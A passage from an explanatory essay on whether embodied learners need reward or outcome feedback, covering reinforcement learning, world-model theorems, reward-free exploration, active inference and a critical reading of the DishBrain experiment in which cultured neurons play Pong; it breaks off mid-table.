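# Do embodied agents need feedback on their actions to learn? Reward and outcome signals in living neurons, animals and machines

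## What counts as feedback

An embodied agent is a system that senses a world and acts in it, so that its actions can change what it senses next. Animals and robots are embodied agents, and so are a program that steers a video game character and a culture of living neurons once a chip connects it to a simulation. Psychologists, neuroscientists and engineers disagree about what such an agent needs in order to learn useful behaviour. Some think it must receive a signal about the results of its actions, such as food, pain or a score. Others think sensory input with enough structure is sufficient, and that the agent can work out the rest by predicting what comes next. The answer has practical consequences for machines, because a score is also one of the main ways engineers give a machine its aims.

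*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that connected neurons in a dish to a version of the arcade game Pong, in which a player slides a paddle up and down one edge of a screen to hit a ball. A learner could receive the ball's position at every moment but never receive any sign that the paddle hit or missed. Could it still get better at the game? Interpreting an experiment like this depends on exactly which signals the learner still receives without that sign. At least four kinds of signal could reach it.

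### Four signals

Passive input is structured sensory input that the agent's actions do not change. Suppose the learner receives the ball's height on the screen, and a wall just behind the paddle returns every ball the paddle misses. The ball then follows much the same path whatever the paddle does, so the learner receives much the same input.

Action-dependent input changes with what the agent does, without marking any result as good or bad. In the paddle game, the ball's height relative to the paddle is an input of this kind. When the paddle moves up, the ball appears lower, so the learner can discover which of its outputs moves the paddle, and in which direction. It could even work out when a hit has happened, since the relative height is close to zero at the moment the ball arrives, but nothing in the input makes a hit count for more than a miss.

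Outcome feedback is a distinct signal that follows success or failure and differs between the two. For example, a steady tone could follow each hit and a burst of noise each miss. The signal need not be a number, and it need not be pleasant or unpleasant. It can even be an absence of stimulation. In one version of the Pong experiment, the software cut off all stimulation for a few seconds after a miss. Kagan and colleagues count this silence as feedback because it is a change in the culture's surroundings that depends on what the culture did.

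Reward is a number that scores an outcome and that the agent's learning rule works to increase, for example 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. A scoreboard's count of hits is not a reward if nothing in the learner responds to it, and a burst of stimulation is not a reward merely because an experimenter delivers it after a success.

The claim that an agent learned "without reward" can therefore mean any of these:

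- The learner had no number to maximise, but it still got a tone after each hit and noise after each miss.
- It had neither number nor tone, but its movements still changed what it sensed.
- It had only the ball's path to watch, and its movements changed nothing.

People who say "without reward" do not always specify which kinds of feedback are missing, and the differences between them are large. If a learner improves when it gets tones and noise as feedback, that is no evidence that watching the ball would have been enough. A learner that can only watch also cannot see its own movements take effect, so its failure is no evidence that it needed a numerical reward.

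### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from reward. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, which in the game might be the positions of the ball and the paddle. It takes an action *a*, which can be up, down or stay. The world then moves to a new state *s′*, and the agent receives a reward *r*. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. A policy can be probabilistic. For example, it might choose "up" nine times in ten when the ball is above the paddle.

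The agent's task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, and not merely on the next step. The quantity it tries to maximise is the discounted return:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … = Σ γᵏrₖ₊₁, with k running from 0 upwards

Here r₁ is the reward on the coming step, r₂ the reward on the step after it, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a hit worth 1 on the third step adds 0.9² = 0.81 to the return, and the same hit on the tenth step adds about 0.39. If γ is 0, only the next reward counts, which is useless in a game where the paddle has to start moving well before the ball arrives.

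Since the agent cannot see the future, it learns to estimate it. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state *s* if it goes on following its present policy. Values have a convenient property: the value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. An agent can therefore check its estimates against each other after a single step, without waiting for the rally to end. The mismatch is the reward prediction error:

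δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

δ is positive when things are going better than the agent estimated and negative when they are going worse. The agent then changes its estimate by a small fraction α (alpha) of the error, so the new V(s) is the old V(s) + αδ.

Suppose the ball is two steps away with the paddle in line, and the agent values this state at 0.5. One step later, the paddle is still in line and the agent values the new state at 0.8, but no reward has arrived. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the error is δ = 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and the estimate for the earlier state rises from 0.5 to 0.522. If the paddle then hits the ball, the reward is 1, and if the rally counts as finished, there is no further value to add. The error is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the estimate of 0.8 rises to 0.82. If the paddle misses, the error is 0 − 0.8 = −0.8, and the estimate falls to 0.72.

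The estimate for the earlier state rose before any reward arrived. Over many rallies, the value of a hit spreads backwards in this way to the positions and movements that lead to it. In a common design called actor-critic, the same error, δ, also adjusts the policy. A positive δ makes the agent more likely to repeat the action it just took in that state, and a negative δ makes it less likely.

The formula also shows why reward is central to this kind of learner. If every reward is 0 and every value starts at 0, then δ is 0 on every step, and the values and policy never change, however long the agent watches the ball. This result is specific to this learning rule, and other learners may use different rules.

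Reward also scores only the action the agent took. It doesn't show which action would have been best, so the agent has to try different ones. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Patel, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) points out that maximising reward has no built-in drive to explore, so designers have to add one, for instance by making the agent act at random on a small share of its steps. The paper contrasts reward maximisation with active inference, the theory that agents act to make their sensations match what they expect or prefer.

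An agent can also compute a reward from its own experience instead of receiving one from a task. This is called an intrinsic reward. It might be the size of the error in the agent's latest prediction, so that more surprising events produce larger rewards. The return, the value function and δ work as before. Researchers often call such an agent reward-free, meaning that it never received a task score, although it is maximising a reward on every step.

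### Learning by prediction and by copying

In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict parts of its data from other parts, without labels or rewards. A learner in the paddle game could predict the ball's next position from its last few positions, compare the prediction with what arrives, and adjust itself to reduce the difference. If its predictions also take account of the action it has just chosen, it is learning a world model, which predicts what the learner will sense next from what it senses now and what it does. The data supply a correction at every step. This correction resembles feedback but does not favour success, because a perfectly predicted miss and a perfectly predicted hit both produce no error.

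Imitation learning trains a policy to copy recorded actions. An engineer records a good player, pairs each position of the ball with the player's move, and adjusts the policy until it makes the same moves. The learner needs no reward and may never control the paddle during training. Each example is in one respect richer than a reward, because it gives the move to make and not just a score for the move made. But someone has to choose whose games to record. If the engineer kept only the winner's games, they used a judgement about outcomes to select the data, and it would be odd to say the policy was learned from sensory input alone.

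### Giving neurons a body

A neuronal culture has no eyes or muscles, so researchers grow it on an electrode array, a chip that records the electrical activity of the neurons on its surface and stimulates them with small pulses. In *The technology, opportunities, and challenges of Synthetic Biological Intelligence*, Kagan, Gyngell and colleagues (2023) write that the equipment must record the activity, pass it to a virtual or physical system where it can have an effect, and return information that changes with that effect, ideally in real time. This is a closed loop. In an open loop, the culture's activity does not influence what it receives next.

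Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, write one pass round the loop as three functions in a row:

y = d(b(e(x)))

The input x is a fact about the simulated world. Encoding, e, turns it into a pattern of pulses. The biological step, b, is whatever the neurons do in response, and decoding, d, turns their activity into an action y. Only b can change during a trial, so the software cannot do the learning for the neurons.

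In Pong, eight stimulation electrodes encoded the ball's position. A different electrode fired depending on where the ball was relative to the paddle (place coding), and the pulse rate rose as the ball approached, from 4 pulses a second at the far wall to 40 when it reached the paddle's side (rate coding). Zhou and colleagues use a six-by-six grid in which the agent looks for food by following a simulated smell. The sensor has three readings, for a smell that is strongest ahead, strongest to the left, or strongest to the right or behind, and the software translates each reading into a pulse frequency.

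For decoding, they divide the array into regions and assign each an action, such as forward, turn left or turn right. The software counts the spikes (the neurons' electrical discharges) in each region, corrects for that region's normal activity, and carries out the action assigned to the most active one. Pong needed two kinds of region, one for up and one for down. The assignment is arbitrary, as the neurons in the "up" region have no inherent connection to going up. A culture that is more active on one side will drive the paddle to the edge of the screen and keep it there, so Kagan and colleagues had to scale the activity of the regions to compensate.

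Zhou and colleagues treat feedback as a special form of encoding that follows the culture's response and is meant to change how it responds next time. The software delivers five regular bursts of pulses after a step with a positive score, and stimulates electrodes at random after a step that scores zero or less. The regular bursts should reinforce the response that led to an outcome favourable "from the perspective of the designer", and the random stimulation should push the culture towards a different response.

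The experimenters call the score a reward, and inside the computer it is one, or at least a number of the right kind, but the neurons receive a pattern of pulses. Experiments have yet to settle whether living tissue changes so as to get more of one pattern and less of another. Until they do, "outcome feedback" is the safer term. Patel and colleagues add that one can map rewards onto electrical or chemical stimuli, but that it is hard to know how to calibrate them.

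Researchers also use "closed loop" loosely. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes cultures that receive images of handwritten digits as pulses. In the open-loop phase, the experimenters give no feedback and use the responses to learn which activity goes with which digit. In the closed-loop phase, the culture gets feedback that depends on its decoded answer. That answer does not normally change which digit comes next, so the feedback is the only input that depends on it. In their Pong experiment, Kagan and colleagues use "open-loop" for a condition with no feedback, in which the ball bounced on after a miss. But their methods section describes stimulation that encodes the ball's position relative to the paddle. If so, the paddle's movements still changed the stimulation even without outcome feedback.

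### Representation, behaviour and goal

"Learning" can refer to acquiring a representation, a behaviour or a goal, and people often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

A representation is an internal state that carries information about the world. In this modest sense, a culture represents the ball's position if an experimenter can read the position off its activity, even if the culture never uses that information. Patel and colleagues describe a method built on this, reservoir computing, which feeds signals into a culture and trains only a separate piece of software to interpret the response. If such a system recognises a pattern, the software may account for much of the success. They add that the neurons may still reorganise themselves under stimulation, so the two contributions cannot always be separated cleanly.

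A learned behaviour is a change in how the agent acts that improves its results. Zhou and colleagues use "learning" in this sense, tying the word to measurable performance on a task. A good representation does not guarantee such a change. A learner could predict the ball's path exactly and still leave the paddle in a corner, because an accurate prediction does not determine how the learner acts on it. Behaviour can also improve with a very poor representation, if a crude reflex happens to suit the game.

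A goal is harder to define. Roughly, an agent has one if it pursues an outcome and will change its methods when the old ones stop working. Suppose an experimenter cuts a hole in the middle of the paddle. A learner that has only the habit of keeping the paddle level with the ball will let every ball through. A learner whose goal is to hit the ball would move the paddle off centre once it noticed the hole, without needing another round of feedback on its hits and misses. Before the hole is there, the two play alike and earn the same reward, so an observer cannot tell them apart by a rising score.

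The literature on cultured neurons uses "goal-directed" more loosely than this. *Beyond Silicon* (2026), a review of physical neural computing, applies "goal-directed learning" to the Pong cultures, and Kagan and colleagues write of "externally defined goal-directed behavior". The qualifier "externally defined" matters because the experimenters chose the goal and measured the culture against it. The same caution applies to a machine that maximises a reward. Its designers set the reward to reflect what they wanted, but the trained policy may have the goal of hitting the ball or only a habit of staying level with it.

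## What theory says can be learned without feedback

A smaller version of the paddle game can be analysed by counting. The ball lands on the left, in the middle or on the right, equally often. The learner sees where it will land and then makes one of three moves, A, B or C. Each move takes the paddle to a different one of these positions, but the learner doesn't know which move goes where. The moves can be paired with the positions in six ways, all equally likely before play begins. The paddle hits the ball if both end up in the same position.

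### Three positions, three moves

With passive input, the learner sees only where each ball lands. It never sees the paddle, and no sound follows a hit or a miss. If it chooses A for balls on the left, B for the middle and C for the right, all three choices are correct under one of the six matchings, one is correct under three matchings, and none is correct under the other two. That makes six correct choices out of eighteen, a hit rate of one third. Every other rule has the same average, because any move for a given ball is correct under exactly two of the six matchings.

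More data does not help. If the ball lands left, middle, right in a fixed rotation, the learner can come to predict every landing but will still hit only one ball in three on average, because the rotation is the same under all six matchings of moves to positions. The rotation is also the same whether the experimenter wants the paddle to hit the ball or dodge it. A learning rule can therefore favour hitting on this evidence only if its builder built in both that bias and the knowledge of which move goes where. The learner would then hit every ball from the start, so it would not have learned to do so from watching.

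With outcome feedback, the learner hears a tone after each hit and a burst of noise after each miss. Suppose the ball lands on the left and the learner tries A. If it hears the tone, A is the right move for that position. If it hears noise, it tries B the next time the ball lands there, and if B also fails, the right move must be C. Two trials per position are always enough, so a learner that treats the three positions as separate problems needs at most six trials, and five on average.

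The tone distinguishes a hit from a miss, but something in the learner still has to favour one of them. A learner whose rule favoured whatever led to noise would use the same signal to learn to dodge.

In the last case, the learner hears no sounds but can see the paddle, so its input depends on its actions. It plays A and the paddle goes left. It plays B and the paddle goes right, so C must go to the middle. After two trials it has a complete world model of the paddle. This takes fewer trials than the hit-or-miss method because what it learns about a move holds for every ball. If the experimenter then gives it the goal "put the paddle where the ball lands", it can work out the right move for every position with no reward and no more practice. It can do the same for the goal "keep the paddle away from the ball". Its model of the paddle is the same in both cases, so the goal has to come from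 outside the model.

### Seeing and doing

Real environments have chance, hidden causes and long chains of steps. The general results show which parts of the example carry over.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted questions about causes into three layers. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) matches the layers to seeing, doing and imagining. "How often does the ball land on the left?" is about seeing. "Where will the paddle go if I play A?" is about doing. "I played A and missed, so would B have hit?" is about imagining, because the learner can't go back and play that ball again.

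Their main theorem is that data from one layer almost never determines the answers at a higher layer. "Almost never" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible causal systems, so a system drawn at random would practically never be one. The exceptions are typically systems with deterministic relationships. In the three-position game, for example, a learner that knows what each move does can also answer the question about B.

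An example from the same work shows how observation can mislead. Doctors prescribe a drug partly because of a symptom that only patients with a hidden trait show. With the drug, patients who have the trait survive and the others die. In the records, the survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among treated patients than among untreated ones. Yet 25% of patients would survive if everyone received the drug, compared with 40% if no one did. A learner with unlimited records who didn't know how doctors choose whom to treat could conclude that everyone should take the drug.

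The theorem applies to learners that start with no causal knowledge. Bareinboim and colleagues also describe methods that combine observations with partial knowledge of the causal structure, and these can sometimes recover the effect of an action nobody has tried. Without such knowledge, the learner needs data from interventions, but it does not need a reward. A learner that tries the moves and sees where the paddle goes has intervened, even if no one tells it how well it did.

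### Learning from other people's experiments

Passive data can include a record of somebody else's interventions, so the limit is less severe in practice than it first appears. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a learner could pick up a method of experimenting purely by imitation, then use it on a system it had never seen.

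Each episode of the simplest task had five variables linked by a new random causal network. An expert program set each variable in turn and measured how the others changed. It then received the goal of making a particular variable as large as possible, and chose the best intervention. The learner trained only by copying the expert's actions. The variable D never affected the variable E, directly or indirectly, in the training networks, but it strongly affected E in the test networks, and the learner had to run its own experiments to find this out.

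The learner scored close to the best possible reward on the test networks. Simpler strategies, such as repeating whichever intervention had produced the highest value so far, could also have earned some reward, but the learner's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than any of the four simpler strategies tested. In a version with ten variables, five of which mattered, the learner also experimented correctly on combinations of variables that had never appeared together in training.

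In the three-position game, the equivalent would be recordings of an expert who meets a new matching in every session, tries two moves, watches the paddle and then plays perfectly. A learner that copied the expert could learn to try moves, watch what happens and use what it saw, and this procedure would work even under a matching that wasn't in the recordings. The counting argument still holds, because a learner that sees only the ball has no moves to copy.

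This works only if the learner can act at test time and the recordings contain experiments and their results. Lampinen and colleagues found that merely observing the new system was not enough. The recordings in their study also came from a near-optimal expert, so the data was already selected for good outcomes. In a harder task with coloured and textured objects, the learner had to discover which feature made an object rewarding by picking objects up and noticing whether a reward arrived. Rewards did not adjust its policy during training, but its input still included outcome feedback.

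Explanations in words also helped Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The researchers gave it four worked examples of the object task in which one feature was never the right answer. It could solve new cases where that feature was the answer, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal networks were small and had no cycles, and they expect agents with active training to develop more robust strategies in general. I think their result shows that passive training is a much smaller handicap when the data contains actions and their consequences.

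### What a capable agent must have learned

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind start with an agent that already performs well and work backwards to what it must have learned, however it was trained.

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it has low regret under a large enough set of changes to that environment. Regret is the gap between the expected score of the best possible policy and that of the agent. The model's errors shrink to zero as regret does.

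The proof recovers the model from the agent's decisions. One of two changes is applied to the environment, the first with probability *p* and the second otherwise, and *p* is slowly raised until an optimal agent switches decisions. At that point, the two decisions have equal expected scores, which gives an equation relating the probabilities in the environment. Enough of these equations determine both the probabilities and which variables cause which.

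The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The agent must cope with every mixture of "local" changes to the environment's variables, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value. The best decision must depend on the state of the environment, and the result holds for almost all environments. The most awkward assumption for embodied agents is that the agent's decision must not affect the score through its effects on the environment. This is true of diagnosing a patient but not of steering a paddle over many steps. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem to extend to tasks like steering, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proof.

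They also warn that the theorem does not guarantee that training on reward will produce a causal model. Training an agent to score well in many environments gives it an incentive to learn the correct causal model, but it can't do so if its training data fits more than one.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers actions that change the environment. It uses "world model" narrowly, to mean an estimate of the probability that the environment moves from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*. People also apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and action policies, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out.

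The agent in this theorem receives a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent succeeds at least (1 − *f*) times as often as the best possible agent, where *f* is its failure rate. Then its policy contains an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − f))]

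If move A takes the paddle left nine times in ten and otherwise slips, P = 0.9. With *f* = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.14 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most about 0.045 for one that can handle depth 101. Longer plans require a more accurate model because small errors in modelling each step add up.

The researchers extract the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. For example, they could ask it to play A a hundred times and make the paddle go left either at most 80 times or more than 80 times. An agent that reliably pursues the option more likely to succeed must have information about how often A works. Repeating the question with different thresholds narrows down the probability.

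This theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent observes in full, with fixed transition probabilities and a route from every state to every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims in its title to extend the result beyond full observation. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model of this kind. Similarly, the hit-or-miss learner in the three-position game can play perfectly from a list of three right answers.

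In a small experiment, agents learned from records of random actions in an environment with 20 states, 5 actions and no reward function. The trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered models had low average error and improved as the agents mastered deeper goals.

The theorem does not establish whether an agent learns from reward or prediction, but it does clarify that a model alone yields neither a goal nor a policy. A planner needs both a model and a goal to produce a policy. Richens and colleagues recover a model from a policy and a goal, and other methods infer a goal from a policy and a model.

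### Can a number express any goal?

Reinforcement learning specifies the agent's goal through a reward, which is a number the agent receives. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of this number. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adopts this hypothesis as a working assumption.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise in *Reward is enough* that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities that people study in natural and artificial intelligence, including knowledge, learning and perception. An agent would acquire these abilities because they help it earn reward. The paper does not prove this hypothesis. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reject the idea that a reward expressed as a single number is enough to produce these abilities.

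*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, which is a reward that depends only on the current state and action. It also gives efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task has such a reward and construct one if it does. The results assume a finite environment that the designer knows.

The three-position game shows that a Markov reward, which depends only on the current ball position and move, cannot express some tasks. Suppose the task is to use the same move for every ball, either A or B. Always playing A should then be as good as always playing B, and both should beat any mixture. But if both are optimal, A must earn at least as much as B at each ball position, and B at least as much as A. The two moves therefore earn the same at every position, so a policy that plays A for some balls and B for others is also optimal.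 A reward that also depended on the previous move could express the task.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) aims to identify the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis is true. Work of this kind starts from the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which require, for instance, that an agent can rank any two options and that its preferences are never circular. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a result that adds two axioms and one assumption to give necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward, provided the discount may vary from one transition to another.

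The theorems are about describing a goal, so they don't show that an agent has to receive rewards to learn. A designer could write the goal as a reward function and give it to an agent that already has a world model. The agent could then calculate how much reward each plan would bring without ever having received any.

### Exploring before the reward is known

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) works out how much experience such an agent would need. In the exploration phase, the agent acts for a number of episodes without any task reward and records the states it visits and the actions it takes. In the planning phase, it can no longer act. It receives a reward function, which an adversary may have chosen, and must compute a policy whose expected return is within ε of the best possible.

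For an environment with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, their algorithm needs on the order of

H⁵S²A / ε²

episodes of exploration, leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that matter less when ε is small. They also prove that no algorithm can manage in general with fewer than about H²S²A / ε². If the agent knows the reward in advance, about H²SA / ε² episodes are enough. Not knowing the reward therefore costs an extra factor of S in the worst case. With 1,000 states, that could mean a thousand times as many episodes.

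In return, the same data works for any number of reward functions. An agent that learned each task separately would have to collect new data every time, so exploring first can require less data overall when there are many tasks or when designers keep revising the reward.

How much harder it is to learn without rewards depends on the setting. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improves on the bound of Jin and colleagues with a simpler algorithm. According to its title, *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) finds no added difficulty in linear Markov decision processes, where transitions and rewards are linear functions of known features.

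The exploration still uses intrinsic rewards, as in curiosity algorithms. The algorithm of Jin and colleagues takes each state and step in turn, assigns a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning method to find policies that get there. It then runs a random selection of these policies and records what happens. It can ignore states that every policy is very unlikely to reach, since they hardly affect the return.

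### Active inference

Active inference tries to do without a separate reward. The neuroscientist Karl Friston developed it from the free energy principle, according to which living things act and perceive to keep surprise low. The surprise of an observation *o* is −ln p(o), where p(o) is the probability of *o* under the agent's model, so less probable observations have higher surprise.

Surprise is usually too hard to compute directly, so the agent works with an upper limit on it, the variational free energy. *The Physics and Metaphysics of Social Powers* gives it in this form:

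F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

Here *s* is the hidden state of the world, q(s) is what the agent currently believes about it, and p(s|o) is what it should believe after seeing *o*. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical.

Suppose the learner sees the ball through a sensor that reports the right position 80% of the time and each wrong one 10% of the time. The learner begins with a belief of one third for each position, and the sensor reports "left". If the learner keeps its old belief, F is about 1.61. If it changes to the correct belief, 80% left and 10% for each of the others, D falls to zero and F falls to 1.10, which is the surprise. Minimising F has improved the learner's perception but hasn't given it a reason to hit the ball.

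To choose actions, the agent compares policies by their expected free energy, and prefers the lowest. In its usual form, this is:

G(π) = −E[D(q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π))] − E[ln p(o|C)]

E is an average over the observations the agent expects under policy π. The first term is information gain, or how much those observations should change the agent's beliefs. The second term measures how well they fit its prior preferences, written as a probability distribution C over observations. Both terms have a minus sign, so informative and preferred observations lower G.

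In the example with three moves, suppose the learner can see clearly where the ball will land and where the paddle goes. Its preferences give a probability of 0.8 to finding the paddle at the ball's position and 0.1 to each of the other two positions. At first it has no idea where any move leads, so trying one would give it ln 3, or about 1.10, nats of information. The preference part of G is 1.61, and subtracting the information leaves a G of 0.51. Moves with known results give no further information, so G is 0.22 for a known hit and 2.30 for a known miss. The learner therefore plays a known hit if it has one, and otherwise tries something new before it repeats a known miss.

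If the learner instead prefers all three positions equally, at one third each, an untried move has a G of 0 and any familiar move has a G of 1.10. The learner tries moves until it knows where they all lead. After that, like the learner with a world model and no goal, it has no reason to choose one move over another.

### The dark room

One objection to the idea that agents act to avoid surprise is that they would then find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing unexpected would happen. The review *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a version of this objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who concludes that perception and action must have purposes beyond reducing surprise.

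Friston, Chris Thornton and Andy Clark addressed the dark-room problem in a 2012 paper. The standard reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, the agent minimises H[S|m] over the long run, which is the unpredictability of its states given its model *m*, rather than H[S], their unpredictability as such. A human model includes expectations of food, water and company that come from natural selection or experience. A person who sat in the dark would soon become hungry and thirsty, which would be very surprising given that model. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat might be perfectly comfortable in the dark.

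I think the reply defeats the objection as stated, but its explanation depends entirely on the agent's expectations. An animal with the right expectations leaves the room, while an agent that expected darkness would stay. Evolution can give an animal its expectations, but a machine's designer has to choose them or arrange for the machine to learn them.

### Are preferences just rewards?

A preference can be rewritten as a reward. For any reward r(o), setting p(o|C) proportional to e raised to the power r(o) makes ln p(o|C) equal to r(o) minus a constant. The preference part of G then favours exactly the policies with the highest expected reward. In the example above, preferring a hit at 0.8 and each kind of miss at 0.1 is equivalent to a reward of ln 8, about 2.08, for a hit and 0 for a miss.

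*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that standard active inference can produce reward-maximising actions when planning one step ahead, but not in general over longer horizons. A recursive form, in which the agent also considers how its future beliefs will affect its future choices, can do so over any finite horizon.

So prior preferences specify which outcomes are good, as a reward function does. Active inference still differs from reward maximisation in two ways. Information gain gives the agent a built-in reason to explore, which reward maximisation lacks. The agent also doesn't need to be sent a score after each action, because it can compare what it senses with preferences it already has. Active inference therefore describes how an agent could act well without receiving reward, but the designer who sets the preference for a hit at 0.8 has still supplied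 the goal.

An experimenter cannot program a preference for hits into living neurons. Kagan and colleagues instead assumed that neurons favour predictable input, and delivered unpredictable stimulation after a miss.

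## The experiment in which cultured neurons played Pong

Kagan and colleagues built a system called DishBrain to test a prediction of active inference, that unpredictable stimulation after misses would push neurons towards hitting the ball. They took mouse cells from the cortex of embryos and put about 800,000 on each chip. They also grew human cortical neurons from stem cells, with about a million cells on each chip in the main comparison. Each chip had some 26,000 electrodes on eight square millimetres. The software recorded from 1,024 of them, but only eight carried information about the game to the neurons.

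### A session of play

Every 10 milliseconds, the software counted the spikes in two motor regions, moved the paddle up or down depending on which region was more active, and then moved the ball. Weak 75-millivolt pulses encoded the ball's position through the place and rate coding described earlier. A spike could affect the next stimulation within about 5 milliseconds.

When the paddle hit the ball, all eight electrodes stimulated the neurons together at 100 pulses a second for a tenth of a second, and the rally continued. When it missed, the electrodes stimulated them at random places and times for four seconds, at 5 pulses a second and twice the usual voltage. Kagan and colleagues expected the higher voltage to make neurons fire whatever state they were in. After a four-second pause, the ball set off again in a random direction.

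Pulses from the chip can register as spikes, so a chip could seem to play without neurons. This happened in a pilot study, and Kagan and colleagues later found that the filter meant to remove false spikes was failing. They replaced it with a rule that ignores the motor regions whenever the software sends a pulse. They also split each motor region into separate patches, so that activity spreading from the sensory electrodes would not by itself push the paddle towards the ball. An algorithm had picked this layout in a pilot by trying several and favouring those that gave longer rallies.

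### How much the cultures improved

The main comparison covers 399 sessions of 20 minutes each.

| What moved the paddle | Sessions | Separate units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mouse neurons | 101 | 9 cultures |
| Human neurons | 138 | 11 cultures |
| Chips with growth medium and no cells | 80 | 6 chips |
| Resting cultures that received no stimulation | 42 | 20 cultures |
| Simulated noise | 38 | 3 random seeds |

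Kagan and colleagues compared the average rally length (the number of hits before a miss) in the first five minutes with the average in the last fifteen. It rose significantly for the mouse neurons (t = 6.15) and the human neurons (t = 10.44), but not for any of the controls. In the last fifteen minutes, both kinds of culture had longer rallies than every control group.

These figures show that the gain was unlikely to be chance, but not how large it was. The article plots the average rally lengths without stating them in its text. A rough size can be worked out from the test statistic, because dividing t by the square root of the number of sessions gives the average gain in units of its own spread:

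10.44 / √138 ≈ 0.89

So the human cultures' average gain was a little under one standard deviation of the gains across sessions. If the gains followed a bell curve, about four in five sessions would show some improvement, compared with about half if there were no learning. That's a respectable effect, though it doesn't mean the cultures were good at Pong.

Part of the human cultures' gain was also recovery from a bad start. In the first five minutes, they did significantly worse than the mouse cultures, the simulated noise and the chips with no cells on them. Kagan and colleagues suggest that this was due to poor initial control or perhaps exploration. The human cultures later overtook all the controls, so recovery can't explain the whole gain, but their gain over the session was larger than their final margin above chance.

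Results on other measures were also mixed. As the session went on, both human and mouse cultures had fewer "aces" (balls missed without a single hit) and more rallies of over three hits. By the end, though, the human cultures did not have significantly more of these long rallies than resting cultures or empty chips. The mouse cultures did, but they had no fewer aces than the empty chips.

The controls do rule out some simple explanations. Electrically inactive kidney cells did not improve. Greater paddle movement does not explain the result either, because the simulated noise moved the paddle more than any other group and performed no better than the other controls.

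The improvement was also short-lived. Kagan and colleagues tested the cultures over several days and found no robust learning from one session to the next. The cultures seemed to start over each time, which the researchers consider unsurprising because cortical cells are not specialised for long-term memory.

### Were there really 138 human players?

The p value for the human cultures is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹, which matches a t of 10.44 with 137 degrees of freedom. The test therefore treated all 138 sessions as independent, although they came from 11 cultures. Sessions from the same culture share its wiring, density and health, so if one culture happens to suit the game, its dozen or so sessions are not independent evidence.

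A safer test would average the gain within each culture and then compare the 11 averages. The resulting t could be larger or smaller, but if it were the same, the p value would be about one in a million, which is still very strong evidence. The basic finding that rallies got longer could therefore easily hold up, provided that most of the cultures improved.

Comparisons between groups are less reliable. The human cultures slightly outperformed the mouse cultures late in the session. Kagan and colleagues offer this as preliminary evidence that human neurons process information better, but they call the finding auxiliary and say it needs further work. The samples were small (11 cultures against 9), and the human cells had spent far longer in the dish, around 80 days compared with 10 for the mouse cells.

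The researchers did not randomise the experiments or hide the conditions from the people running them, reasoning that the software controlled everything that mattered. They hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis.

Changes inside the cultures would be useful supporting evidence of learning. Activity in the sensory area was more closely correlated with activity in the motor regions during play than at rest. However, the cultures received stimulation only during play, which could produce this difference without any learning. The correlation between the two motor regions is more informative, since good play requires them to act separately. It fell during the first five minutes and then levelled off, but time explained only 1.3% of its variation over those five minutes.

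### Taking the feedback away

The main comparison does not show which part of the stimulation caused the difference. To find out, Kagan and colleagues ran 486 sessions in which mouse and human cultures played under one of three conditions, with three sessions a day for three days. They measured rally length as a percentage increase over the same culture's resting activity.

| | Stimulus (n = 27) | Silent (n = 17) | No feedback (n = 15) |
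| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pulses for the ball's position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| After a hit | Burst on all eight electrodes | No burst | No burst |
| After a miss | Random stimulation, then a pause | No stimulation for the same length of time | The ball bounces on |
| Restart in a random direction after a miss | Yes | Yes | No |
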